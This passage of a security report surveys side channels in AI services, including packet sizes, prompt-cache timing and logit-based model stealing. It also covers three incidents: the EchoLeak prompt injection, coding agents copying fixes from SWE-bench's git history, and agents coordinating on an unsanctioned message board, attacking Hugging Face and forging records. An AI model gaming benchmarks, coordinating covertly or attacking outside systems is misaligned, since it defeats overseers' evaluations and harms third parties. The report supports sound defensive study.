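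Automated checks can also miss this information. The classifier that scored 0.53 on the panda numbers and the language models that approved the dolphin paraphrases both passed data that later changed a student model. The researchers found the effect only because they trained a student on the data and a control alongside it, then compared their answers to the same questions. A person could find many of the clues in pseudonymous posts, but it might take hours per account, so a moderator can't rule them out by skimming a post and seeing no name.

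## Experiments on what outsiders can read from a running AI service

A student model learns its teacher's preferences from text it is given. Outsiders can also learn about text they never receive, by measuring the encrypted messages that carry it or timing the machine that produces it. Companies that run language models created most of these channels while making their services faster, cheaper or easier to use. Researchers have shown that at least five common features of these services leak information.

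| Feature | Secret | Observer | Observable | Where researchers tested it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Streaming an answer token by token | The topic or wording of a conversation | Anyone on the network path | Size and timing of encrypted packets | Live commercial services |
| Prompt cache | What another customer sent earlier | Another customer | Delay before the first token | Live commercial services |
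| Guessing several tokens ahead | The user's question | Anyone on the network path | Number of tokens in each packet | Research prototypes and a test server |
| Skipping inactive neurons | The prompt and the answer | Whoever runs the host machine | Which parts of memory the program uses | Laboratory prototype |
| Returning probabilities with the text | The model's size and part of its weights | Any paying customer | The probabilities | Live models, with OpenAI's permission |

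### Why encryption leaves sizes and times visible

AI services usually encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the system behind the padlock symbol in a web browser. Many TLS connections use a cipher that combines each byte of a message with one byte of a secret, random-looking sequence. The encrypted message is then as long as the original, apart from a small constant C:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

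Some ciphers work on blocks of, say, 16 bytes and round the size up, so an eavesdropper can still measure it, but less precisely. The leak comes from combining TLS with streaming, because a service that sends each token separately reveals hundreds of sizes for a single answer. As McDonald and Bar Or point out in *Whisper Leak* (2025), this is not a flaw in TLS, which still hides the content.

### Reading token lengths

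Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, examined 16 AI services and found that 11 revealed the lengths of their tokens through the sizes of their messages. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot sent the whole answer so far in every message, so each message was longer than the one before by the length of the newest token. The sentence "I need more details about your rash." produces the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, where each word after the first includes the space before it and the full stop is a separate token.

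Many sentences fit the same list of token lengths. If a sentence has gaps for a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, there are nearly 800,000 ways to fill them in English. To choose among the candidates, the researchers trained a language model on GPT-4's answers and the matching token lengths. AI assistants use many stock phrases, especially at the start of an answer, and the model learned to recognise them. When the researchers trained it on general web text instead, its success rate on opening sentences fell from about 55 percent to 5 percent.

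Weiss and colleagues accurately reconstructed 29 percent of the first segments of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55 percent. A first segment is roughly the first sentence. For whole responses, the topic score was 38 percent, and only 5.5 percent were close reconstructions. Their summary reports the 29 and 55 percent as if they applied to whole responses. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of AI services, repeats these two numbers, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives slightly lower ones, 27 and 53 percent.

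The standard for getting the topic right was also loose. The researchers used a program to score how similar two sentences are in meaning and counted any score above 0.5 as a success, a threshold they call subjective. In one success, the true sentence and the reconstruction were both about foods that can help with something, but one was about mental focus and the other about weight loss, so the reconstruction would have misled an eavesdropper who wanted to know about somebody's health.

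In tests on network traffic from real services at quiet times, the method correctly identified the opening topic of 38 percent of answers from ChatGPT in a browser, 41 percent from Copilot, and 53 percent from OpenAI's marketplace of customised assistants. When busy servers sent some tokens together, these rates fell to 36, 30 and 50 percent. OpenAI's programming interface (API), which other software uses to call the model, always sent tokens in pairs, and the rate there was 18 percent.

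The team notified the affected companies and suggested three fixes: adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in larger groups, or sending the whole answer at once. Padding uses more bandwidth, and the other two make the user wait. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts AI models, padded each message with a string of random length.

### Recognising one topic

An eavesdropper may need only the subject of a conversation, not its words. A government looking for dissidents, for example, might only want to know who is discussing a certain subject. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal the subject of a conversation, including on services that send several tokens at once.

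The researchers chose one target topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models. For comparison, they also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, once each. They added random extra spaces to every question so that no provider could answer from a cache, and they recorded the encrypted replies.

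They then trained three kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart: a combination of many small decision trees, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step, and an adapted language model. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of the training data, so a classifier could not succeed just by memorising the replies to particular wordings.

The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of flags that are right) over all levels of recall (the share of target conversations flagged). A perfect classifier scores 100 percent, and random guessing would score about 50 percent here because the two groups were of similar size. According to the paper's text, 17 of the 28 models scored above 98 percent, but its table lists only 12 above 98 percent and 17 above 97 percent. Google's Gemini models scored between 82 and 84 percent, and Amazon's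 Nova models between 71 and 78 percent.

For most models, packet sizes carried nearly all of the signal. On OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the step-by-step network scored 98.3 percent using sizes alone and 75.4 percent using times alone. Changing the setting that controls how random the model's answers are had no statistically significant effect. In an extra experiment with 121,111 recorded conversations, the classifiers' scores kept rising as the researchers added training data, so a well-resourced eavesdropper might do better than the published results.

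The experiment used live services and real encrypted traffic, but it was easier than surveillance. All 100 questions on the target topic were variations on a single theme. Random Quora questions are rarely about financial crime, so the experiment doesn't show whether a classifier could distinguish a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion. Each conversation had only one question and answer. McDonald and Bar Or expect longer conversations to reveal more, but did not test any.

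### When the topic is rare

In the experiment, nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. On a real network, the share would be tiny, and this matters more than any other difference between the two. If the classifier has recall r and false-positive rate f, and there are N background conversations for every target conversation, then

precision = r / (r + N × f).

McDonald and Bar Or estimated how the classifiers would do in practice by assuming 10,000 background conversations for every one about money laundering (N = 10,000). At that ratio, an internet provider watching 10 million background conversations would also see 1,000 about money laundering. A classifier with 50 percent recall would flag 500 of the 1,000. If it also wrongly flagged about one in 2,340 background conversations, it would produce about 4,270 false alarms, and 500 of its 4,770 flags would be correct,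 a precision of 10.5 percent. They project this precision for four of the 28 models at that recall, including OpenAI's o1-mini.

With the same classifier, precision depends heavily on how rare the topic is:

| Background conversations for each target conversation | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 10.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% |

A precision of 10.5 percent may be enough for some purposes. Without the classifier, the internet provider would have to look at about 10,000 conversations to find one on the topic. With it, the provider has to look at about ten flagged conversations. This would be very useful to a police force that can investigate everybody on a short list, though most of the people it investigated would be innocent. The eavesdropper could also wait until the same person triggers several flags. This helps if the errors are independent,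 but an accountant who often asks about financial regulation could trigger false alarms repeatedly.

The most alarming projections are for 17 models on which a classifier reached 100 percent precision at 20 percent recall, again assuming 10,000 background conversations for each target. For eight of these, precision stayed at 100 percent at 50 percent recall. However, the test was too small to support such numbers. It probably included a fifth of the Quora questions, because a single false alarm would then give the false-positive rate of one in 2,340. If so, 100 percent precision means only that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 tries.

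A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 0.13 percent would produce no false alarms in such a test about one time in 20. With 20 percent recall and 10,000 background conversations for each target conversation, its precision would be about 1.5 percent. The researchers repeated the test five times with different splits of the data, which helps somewhat, but even zero false alarms across all 11,716 background questions would be compatible with a precision of about 7 percent. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their own projections conservatively. Their experiment is strong evidence that the channel exists on most of the services, but it provides only weak evidence about how well mass surveillance through it would work.

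### What the providers did, and what still leaked

McDonald and Bar Or began telling providers about the problem in June 2025 and published in November. By then, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied despite repeated messages. The scores for all 28 models date from before the fixes.

OpenAI and Microsoft adopted the fix Cloudflare had used, which adds text of random length to each streamed message. The researchers measured the padding's effect by comparing Microsoft's live service with and without it. They also simulated two other defences, sending tokens in batches of five and mixing in decoy packets, by altering traffic they had recorded.

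| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding (GPT-4o mini at Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% | More bandwidth |
| Batches of five tokens (GPT-4o mini at OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
| Decoy packets (GPT-4o mini at OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These drops look small partly because the researchers chose a model on which the defences worked badly. For most of the other models they tried, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk. Decoy packets were less consistent. They cut the score based on packet sizes from 90 to 72 percent for one of xAI's Grok models, but didn't lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Padding can't hide timing, which probably explains part of the remaining leakage.

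McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, even though the score is still above 90 percent. Their results from before padding support this, because they show that an attack can score high on balanced data and still perform poorly on a rare topic. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4 percent against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service, but its projected precision was only 2.3 percent at 10 percent recall. A better classifier could still undo much of the benefit of padding, and the fixes came with no guarantee about how much an eavesdropper can learn.

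### What an eavesdropper would need

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) adds to the list of things that traffic might reveal. The study used only the sizes, directions and times of packets from 60,000 conversations with ten models. Its classifier identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as mathematics or programming, with 76.7 percent accuracy. In a separate experiment, groups of AI agents worked together on ten kinds of task, and a classifier identified the task with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. Tasks remained detectable from the traffic of only one agent.

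In this laboratory study, Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server and recorded the traffic next to it, where there was little of the noise that a long internet route adds. They assumed that the eavesdropper knows the full list of possible answers and can tell where each conversation starts and stops. Each category contained only ten prompts, repeated 100 times for each model, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise prompts rather than categories. The team found that rewording the prompts made the models harder to identify, but not impossible.

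*Detecting Shadow AI* approaches the same research from the defender's side and examines whether a company could use network traffic to find AI agents that its employees run without permission. The difficulties it lists also apply to spies. An observer needs a recording point on the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability and doesn't identify the person or program responsible. A café owner with a Wi-Fi router has the recording point but probably not the classifiers, whereas a national internet provider has the resources for both.

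None of these papers reports a real eavesdropper using the technique. That is weak evidence of safety, because someone who only listens sends nothing to the AI provider and so leaves no trace in its logs.

### Timing another customer's prompt

A customer can time a shared prompt cache without access to anyone else's network traffic. A language model has to compute intermediate values for every token in a prompt, and the cache saves time by storing those values for reuse. In a decoder-only transformer, the kind of model behind nearly all chatbots, the values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same 1,000 tokens therefore have the same values for those tokens, so the service doesn't have to compute them again for the second prompt.

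A table listing who can change each shared resource and who can detect the changes would make the leak obvious, because every customer who shares the cache can do both.

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching and for caches shared between customers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They played both victim and attacker, using their own accounts. In one set of trials, the victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent and a different ending. In the other set, the attacker sent a random prompt that nobody could have sent before. As in most tests for unintended channels, the only relevant difference between the sets was the victim's earlier request.

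The researchers collected 250 response times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F₁(t) be the share of replies that arrived within time t when the victim had sent the opening before, and F₂(t) the share when nobody had. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = max over t of [F₁(t) − F₂(t)]

Without caching, both sets of times come from the same distribution, so D should be small. The test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a D at least as large as the one observed. The researchers reported caching only if this probability was below one in 100 million, and they used a stricter limit when they ran several tests on the same service. The test does not require the distributions to have a particular shape, which is useful because network delays are irregular.

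The audit detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. For Azure and OpenAI, the sharing affected a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search, not a chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies had documented. This agreement is good evidence that the audit works when the timing difference is large enough.

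The audit can also miss a cache, so a clean result doesn't prove there is none. Replies from DeepSeek's service indicated that it was using stored results, yet Gu and colleagues found no difference in its response times. That cache was separate for each user, so it did no harm. More than half of the services returned their own processing time, often in an undocumented part of the reply. A customer could use that figure to avoid most of the network noise.

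A guess about another customer's prompt is easiest to check when the prompt is long. The researchers could distinguish cached from uncached prompts fairly reliably at 1,000 tokens or more, but their accuracy fell towards chance as prompts got shorter or shared less of their opening.

Extracting an unknown prompt is much harder. A spy could in principle guess it one token at a time, checking each guess before moving on, but one mistake ruins everything that follows, and Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the spy's own request may put the text in the cache. According to their review, another team had extracted prompts in a simulation with no network delays, clearing the cache between measurements, and still needed more than 200 measurements per token on average. Filling in a name or diagnosis in a template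 would be easier, because the spy already knows the rest of the text and has only a short list of possible answers to try.

At least five providers changed their systems or documentation after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI stopped sharing the cache of its search model. The simplest complete protection for customers' prompts is a separate cache for each user. A provider could also delay replies to cached prompts until they look uncached, which would still save computing power, but customers would lose the extra speed. Zhou and colleagues describe a compromise called SafeKV, which shares only text that it classifies as not sensitive. It handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as a system with separate caches and stopped about 94 percent of timing attacks. SafeKV's protection depends on recognising sensitive text correctly, and the earlier experiments on anonymous posts show how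 much ordinary text can reveal.

The cache also revealed the unpublished architecture of text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI embedding model. Gu and colleagues found that the service reused cached work when two prompts began the same way but ended differently. This is possible only if each token's values don't depend on the tokens after it, so they could infer that the model was a decoder-only transformer. Separate caches for each customer would not have prevented this leak, because a customer can detect the reuse using only their own prompts.

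### Guessed tokens and skipped neurons

A language model normally runs once for each token, which is slow. With *speculative decoding*, a smaller model or some other shortcut guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses in a single run. It keeps the guesses before the first mistake and continues from there. The answer has the same quality, but the timing of the output depends on what the model is writing, because predictable phrases come out several tokens at a time and surprising ones come out one token at a time.

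Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested whether an eavesdropper could use this rhythm to recognise a question put to a medical chatbot. They recorded packet sizes for 50 questions about diseases and trained a classifier to tell which question had produced a new recording. Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time. When the model's output was fairly predictable, the classifier was right 78 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the method of guessing ahead. When they made the output more random, accuracy stayed at 99.6 percent for one method but fell to 24 percent for another.

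The eavesdropper in these tests had an exact list of the possible questions. In a harder version, he had trained only on similar questions about common diseases, and he identified the disease or symptom between 20 and 40 percent of the time. Three of the four methods ran as research prototypes on fairly small models, and the fourth ran on a remote server that the researchers had set up. According to Wei and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr showed in 2024 that the delays between packets leaked information on commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Network noise affects packet delays more than packet sizes.

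This channel can survive a fix for another channel. If a service pads every token to the same length, the 2024 attack on token lengths no longer works, but a packet with three tokens is still longer than a packet with one, and Wei and colleagues could still identify more than half of the questions. Padding every packet to one fixed size reduced their attack's accuracy by 98 percent but made the data in each packet 230 times larger. Random padding reduced accuracy by 70 percent and enlarged the data by up to 8.7 times. Collecting the tokens from several runs before sending them reduced accuracy by up to 50 percent without adding any data, but made the stream less smooth.

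One of the methods drew its guesses from a stored collection of text. A customer who could see which guesses succeeded could recover that text at more than 25 tokens per second. Here the secret belonged to the provider, and the observer was an ordinary user who never accessed anyone else's traffic.

The prompts themselves can also leak through memory access. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, and in some models most of them output zero for any given token. To avoid multiplying by zero, some software skips the inactive neurons and never fetches their weights from memory, so the weights it does fetch depend on the text.

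Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, tested what outsiders can read from an AI service running on a confidential virtual machine, a rented computer whose memory is protected even from the company that owns the hardware. A hospital might use one to run a model on patient records in somebody else's data centre. The hardware owner can't read the memory, but its software still manages that memory and can observe which blocks the program requests. Encrypted network traffic similarly hides the content but leaves the pattern of activity visible.

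The researchers reconstructed both prompts and answers almost word for word by watching 100 neurons, less than 0.03 percent of the relevant ones. The reconstructions scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original text and gives 1 for a perfect match. So few neurons are enough because picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 17 bits, and each neuron gives a yes-or-no reading for every token. The researchers also used the language model itself to try the most likely words first. Their monitoring slowed the service by 3.7 to 7.2 percent, which a customer could easily mistake for normal variation.

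Jo and colleagues tested this attack in a laboratory on software that runs models on ordinary processors. The attacker must control the host machine and have the model's original weights, which are available for any model that can be downloaded publicly. The attack still worked with 400 neurons when the customer had privately fine-tuned the model. Large commercial services rely mainly on graphics processors, and the experiment doesn't show whether those leak in the same way. The attack matters to anyone who uses a confidential machine because they don't trust its owner, since the owner can observe this channel.

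### Probabilities that reveal the model

Before choosing a token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Several providers used to return some of these probabilities to customers and let them raise or lower the scores of specific tokens. Developers use such features to check how confident a model is or to stop it from using certain words. The providers documented these features but did not intend them to reveal how the model was built.

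Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that they did. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a table of weights, W, to get scores for all l tokens in the vocabulary:

scores = W × internal numbers

The number h is the model's width, or hidden dimension, which is a rough guide to its total size. It might be a few thousand, whereas l, the number of scores in each answer, can be 100,000. All l scores are calculated from only h numbers, so once a customer has collected the scores for more than h different prompts, each further list of scores is a combination of the earlier ones. The customer can find h by counting the independent lists. On Pythia, an open model with a width of 2,048, new prompts stopped producing independent lists after about 2,048.

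A commercial service returned probabilities for only a few tokens at a time, but the researchers could work out the full list of scores by also using the feature for adjusting scores. They tested five OpenAI models in January 2024, with the company's permission. Finding the widths of the older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), cost $1 and $2. Recovering the whole table W cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, up to a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the service's answers. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the width cost between $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5. The researchers did not extract that model's last layer, but estimated that doing so would cost between $2,000 and $8,000.

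Among these experiments, this is the strongest demonstration on a live service, because the model's owner checked the result. Its practical importance is less clear. Carlini and colleagues recovered one of the model's many layers, see no obvious way to extend the method to the others, and know of no immediate harm from recovering that one. A rival could use the method to estimate a secret model's size but not to rebuild the model.

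After Carlini and colleagues contacted OpenAI and Google, both companies changed their APIs to make the attack impossible or more expensive. The researchers had suggested several defences, such as replacing adjustable scores with a list of banned tokens, adding noise to the probabilities, or refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities. The last defence would make the attack about ten times more expensive but wouldn't prevent it, because a customer can still work out the scores by finding how far they must raise each token's score before the model outputs it. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time, and Carlini and colleagues warn that malicious users could have found it too.

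## Incident reports: channels found after deployment

In those experiments, researchers chose the services and controlled the conditions. Incident reports are rougher evidence, because people usually piece them together afterwards, but they concern systems already in use and can show what the designers had done to prevent the leak. In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, and in SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, the designers had tried to close the channel and apparently believed they had succeeded.

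### An image that carries text out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could extract this material by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

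The channel came from the way a chat window displays an answer. A model can include an image in its answer by writing the image's address. The browser then requests the image from that address, and whoever runs the server can read the request. If the address contains private text, the request carries that text out of the company. The secret is the private text, the observable is the address, and the observer is whoever runs the server. The assistant puts the text there because of instructions hidden in the email, so this is a covert channel, even though the employee doesn't know that any text is leaving.

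Microsoft had several defences in place. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study based on Aim Labs' report, describes how each one failed:

- A classifier looked for hidden instructions in incoming material, but the email read like an ordinary message.
- A filter dealt with links in the assistant's answers, but did not recognise every way of writing one.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft domain offered a way around the rule.

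An attacker can look for a gap in each defence separately and then use all the gaps at once. Three defences that each stop 90 percent of attacks may therefore let through more than the one attack in 1,000 that would be expected if each failed at random. Whoever wrote the list of approved sites also seems to have assumed that a request to a trusted domain goes no further. Microsoft could own the domain without having checked everything the domain could do with a request.

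The general danger was well known by then. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Simon Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He says the risk comes from combining private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. An email assistant needs private data to do its job and can hardly avoid text from strangers, so the way to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove.

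Microsoft's one-sentence public description of the flaw mentions neither images nor the approved domain. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the advisory, records that Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw, that customers didn't need to do anything, and that nobody had exploited it.

The official label is not much more informative. INCIBE's copy, last modified in August 2025, lists the flaw as command injection. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, which Microsoft updated in February 2026, uses a broader category for output that a program fails to make safe before another component uses it. This category fits better because the browser acted on the assistant's output. But the designer of another assistant would still have to read the discoverers' report to learn that images were the problem.

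Microsoft has since published another advisory for the same product, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which also requires no action from customers. The title alone doesn't show whether displayed output was the channel again, because "information disclosure" covers almost any leak.

### Tests that contained their own answers

SWE-bench measures whether an AI agent can repair real software. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, the agent receives the project as it stood just before a human developer fixed a reported fault, and passes if its repair satisfies the same tests as the human's. The human's repair is the secret to be kept from the agent, which is the observer. Many companies have reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people checked by hand.

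The projects use Git, a program that stores every version of the code. To prepare a problem, the benchmark's set-up script downloaded a project's entire history, returned the visible files to the right date, and removed the link to the online copy. But returning the files to an earlier date doesn't erase the later versions, so the human's repair could still be on the disk.

While trying to save disk space, an engineer at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, noticed that an agent might be able to reach later versions of the code through a problem's version history. In one problem from the web framework Django, that history took up 291 of the 330 megabytes the engineer was trying to shrink. The engineer thought an agent should see the past history, as a human developer would, and wrote that access to later versions was "unlikely to be a problem currently" but might become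 one with future models. Epoch kept the history when it shrank the files because it wanted an exact equivalent of the official version.

Agents did begin to read the later versions. Members of the SWE-bench team said they had believed their existing code hid those versions, and that only recent models had exploited the gap, in a small fraction of runs. The size of that fraction was uncertain because the team had made only a quick preliminary search of old runs. The team corrected the agents' environment.

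The leak could also affect how models learn. Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward is for passing the tests, copying the stored repair earns the same reward as working one out. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes this risk and reports that the team moved to the corrected environment. The team also trained another model, Qwen3-32B, in the uncorrected environment and counted its commands that searched the history. This count doesn't show how many of those attempts succeeded or how much they raised the score.

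Removing the version history did not remove every copy of the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models retrieved repairs from the history in SWE-bench Verified, and in other coding tasks copied code from leftover build files or a duplicate source folder. The researchers removed all of these, along with installed copies of the projects. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the software company Poolside, reports that engineers there cleaned up the local project and then found agents looking for the original on GitHub. The attempt failed in the example Poolside gives.

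The same leak turned up in newer benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that it appeared first in SWE-bench and later in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench as affected too. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that one original SWE-Bench Pro setup also reset the files to an earlier state without removing the history. The center fixed its own version but warned that official copies elsewhere might still be vulnerable.

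Organisations have chosen different repairs. *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch now deletes only the history after the original fault report and gives the agent no network access. The Center for AI Safety and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, hide the whole history and give the agent a fresh copy with a single starting version. Hiding everything is easier to get right because nobody has to decide which stored items are too recent, but it removes older changes that a human developer could legitimately consult.

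Cursor ran two benchmarks with and without these restrictions to measure their effect on scores. According to *Coding or Cheating?*, most of one leading model's successes came from finding the existing repair, and its score dropped substantially under the stricter rules. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as the older history or online documentation. Cursor also has its own benchmark built from private code, so it has an interest in showing the weaknesses of public ones. But the finding that the model had retrieved existing repairs doesn't depend on the drop in score.

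In November 2025, the maintainers published a different check, which might look reassuring. They compared submitted repairs with the human ones (SWE-bench, 2025). On the Verified subset, an average of 6.7 percent matched exactly, or about 34 of the 500. No submission exceeded 13 percent except one outlier, which matched 78.7 percent. The outlier's file also held 1,736 answers to problems outside the subset. The maintainers think these extra answers were most plausibly copies of the official repairs, included by accident. On the 500 problems in the subset, the outlier matched 3.2 percent.

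Comparing submissions with the official fixes is good at catching agents that copy a fix word for word, but it would miss an agent that read the fix and then wrote its own version. It can also flag honest work, because some faults have only one obvious one-line fix. A low match rate is therefore weak evidence that agents did not read the history. A record of the commands they ran is better evidence.

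### Agents that shared a package service

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they downloaded software packages through a shared internal service that did not keep its users' activity separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

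The agents could notice each other's downloads before any of them tried to communicate, so the service was a side channel before it became a covert channel. It also may not have been the first such message board. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, notes that OpenAI described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigation didn't cover those earlier boards, so it leaves open whether the people who launched the July evaluation knew about them.

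### Overlooked, dismissed or opened later

A threat model can miss a channel because nobody listed it, because somebody listed it but thought it harmless, or because a later change created it. The three cases only partly fit these explanations.

| | EchoLeak | SWE-bench history | Message board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the designers know of the channel? | Probably, in general form, since they had defences against it | Yes, the maintainers had tried to close it | Reports don't say |
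| Did anyone dismiss it as harmless? | Reports don't say | Epoch thought it unlikely to matter yet | Reports don't say |
| Did a later change matter? | Reports don't say | Yes, newer models began to exploit it | Reports don't say |
| Who found it? | Aim Labs | Users of the benchmark | Outside the investigation's scope |
| What changed? | Microsoft patched the service | The maintainers removed the later history | Outside the investigation's scope |

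These answers come from the defences and from what people said later. None of the reports reproduces the original threat model, so readers can't tell whether it omitted a channel or listed it as already handled by a filter.

The first two cases needed a test of whether the existing defence worked. Microsoft already had a rule about images, and the SWE-bench team already had code to hide later versions, so adding the channel to a list would not have been enough. The SWE-bench maintainers had every answer, so an engineer could have searched a prepared problem for the human-written repair. Microsoft could have planted a harmless marker in a test mailbox and watched for it in outgoing requests, though this would have worked only if its testers also thought of the right kind of email. Information-flow control, which tracks where private data may go, would rely less on recognising each attack.

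As with the pseudonymous forum posts, better models made the SWE-bench history more revealing although the data stayed the same. Epoch's judgement may have been correct when the engineer wrote it. A threat model that lists a channel as harmless because current agents can't use it needs a date and a plan to recheck that claim with each new model.

The message board is the hardest of the three to classify. Every agent needed packages, so the designers must have known that the service existed. They may have thought of it only as a place to download software, as the law firm in the earlier example thought of its shared folder only as storage. The investigators did not report what OpenAI's engineers had assumed about the service.

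### Why the record is incomplete

A leak appears in this record only if people notice it and make it public. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 channels leave a written trace and 100 don't. If people notice half of the first group but only 2 percent of the second, and publish half of what they notice, the public will hear of 25 channels from the first group and one from the second. The three cases fit this pattern, since each left something a person could read: a web request, a list of commands or a board full of messages. The experiments found leaks through timing and packet size on many commercial services, but none of the three cases involved either, probably because such leaks are hard to notice.

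Companies also have some choice about what to disclose. The operator of a hosted service can fix a flaw without asking customers to install anything, so customers may never learn about it. Microsoft said it published the EchoLeak entry for transparency. The number of public entries therefore partly measures how open a company is, and a company that reports ten flaws may be safer than one that reports none.

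Much of the public information about these incidents comes from the companies involved. Microsoft says nobody exploited EchoLeak, and Xiaomi says its finished model doesn't exploit the SWE-bench leak. Both claims may well be true, but outsiders can't easily check them. Academic papers don't necessarily add independent evidence. The case study of EchoLeak, for example, takes its account of the attack from Aim Labs.

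Outside investigators help, but they depend on the company for access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and could remove any non-public information. Greenblatt lists the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs among the questions the investigators did not examine. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that in some editing and redaction decisions they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. They still stand by their conclusions and say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

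Some messages were missing from the records, and there was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. More than 7 percent of the records contained false output that the agents under investigation had deliberately produced. The examples found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators may have missed more convincing forgeries.

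METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the planned countermeasures would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For unintended channels, it would also help to know what the designers had written about the shared resource before the incident.

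Hindsight makes all of these channels look more obvious than they were. Epoch's warning stands out once someone knows that agents read the later versions, but it was a short side note in a long post about file sizes, and nobody has counted the similar warnings that came to nothing. The warning shows that at least one person could foresee the leak, which most incident reports can't establish, but not that a reasonable team would have put it ahead of every other possible problem. For a fairer test, a team could write a dated list of suspected channels before launch, then count how many of them leaked and how many leaks were not on the list.

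## Studies of designers: why threats are left out

Incident reports seldom show why a threat model missed a channel. Experiments come closer to showing this, because researchers decide in advance what a full list would contain and then count what people leave out. Most of this work comes from psychology and general software engineering, and little of it deals with AI or unintended channels. One of the most relevant experiments concerns a car that won't start.

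### A diagram with missing branches

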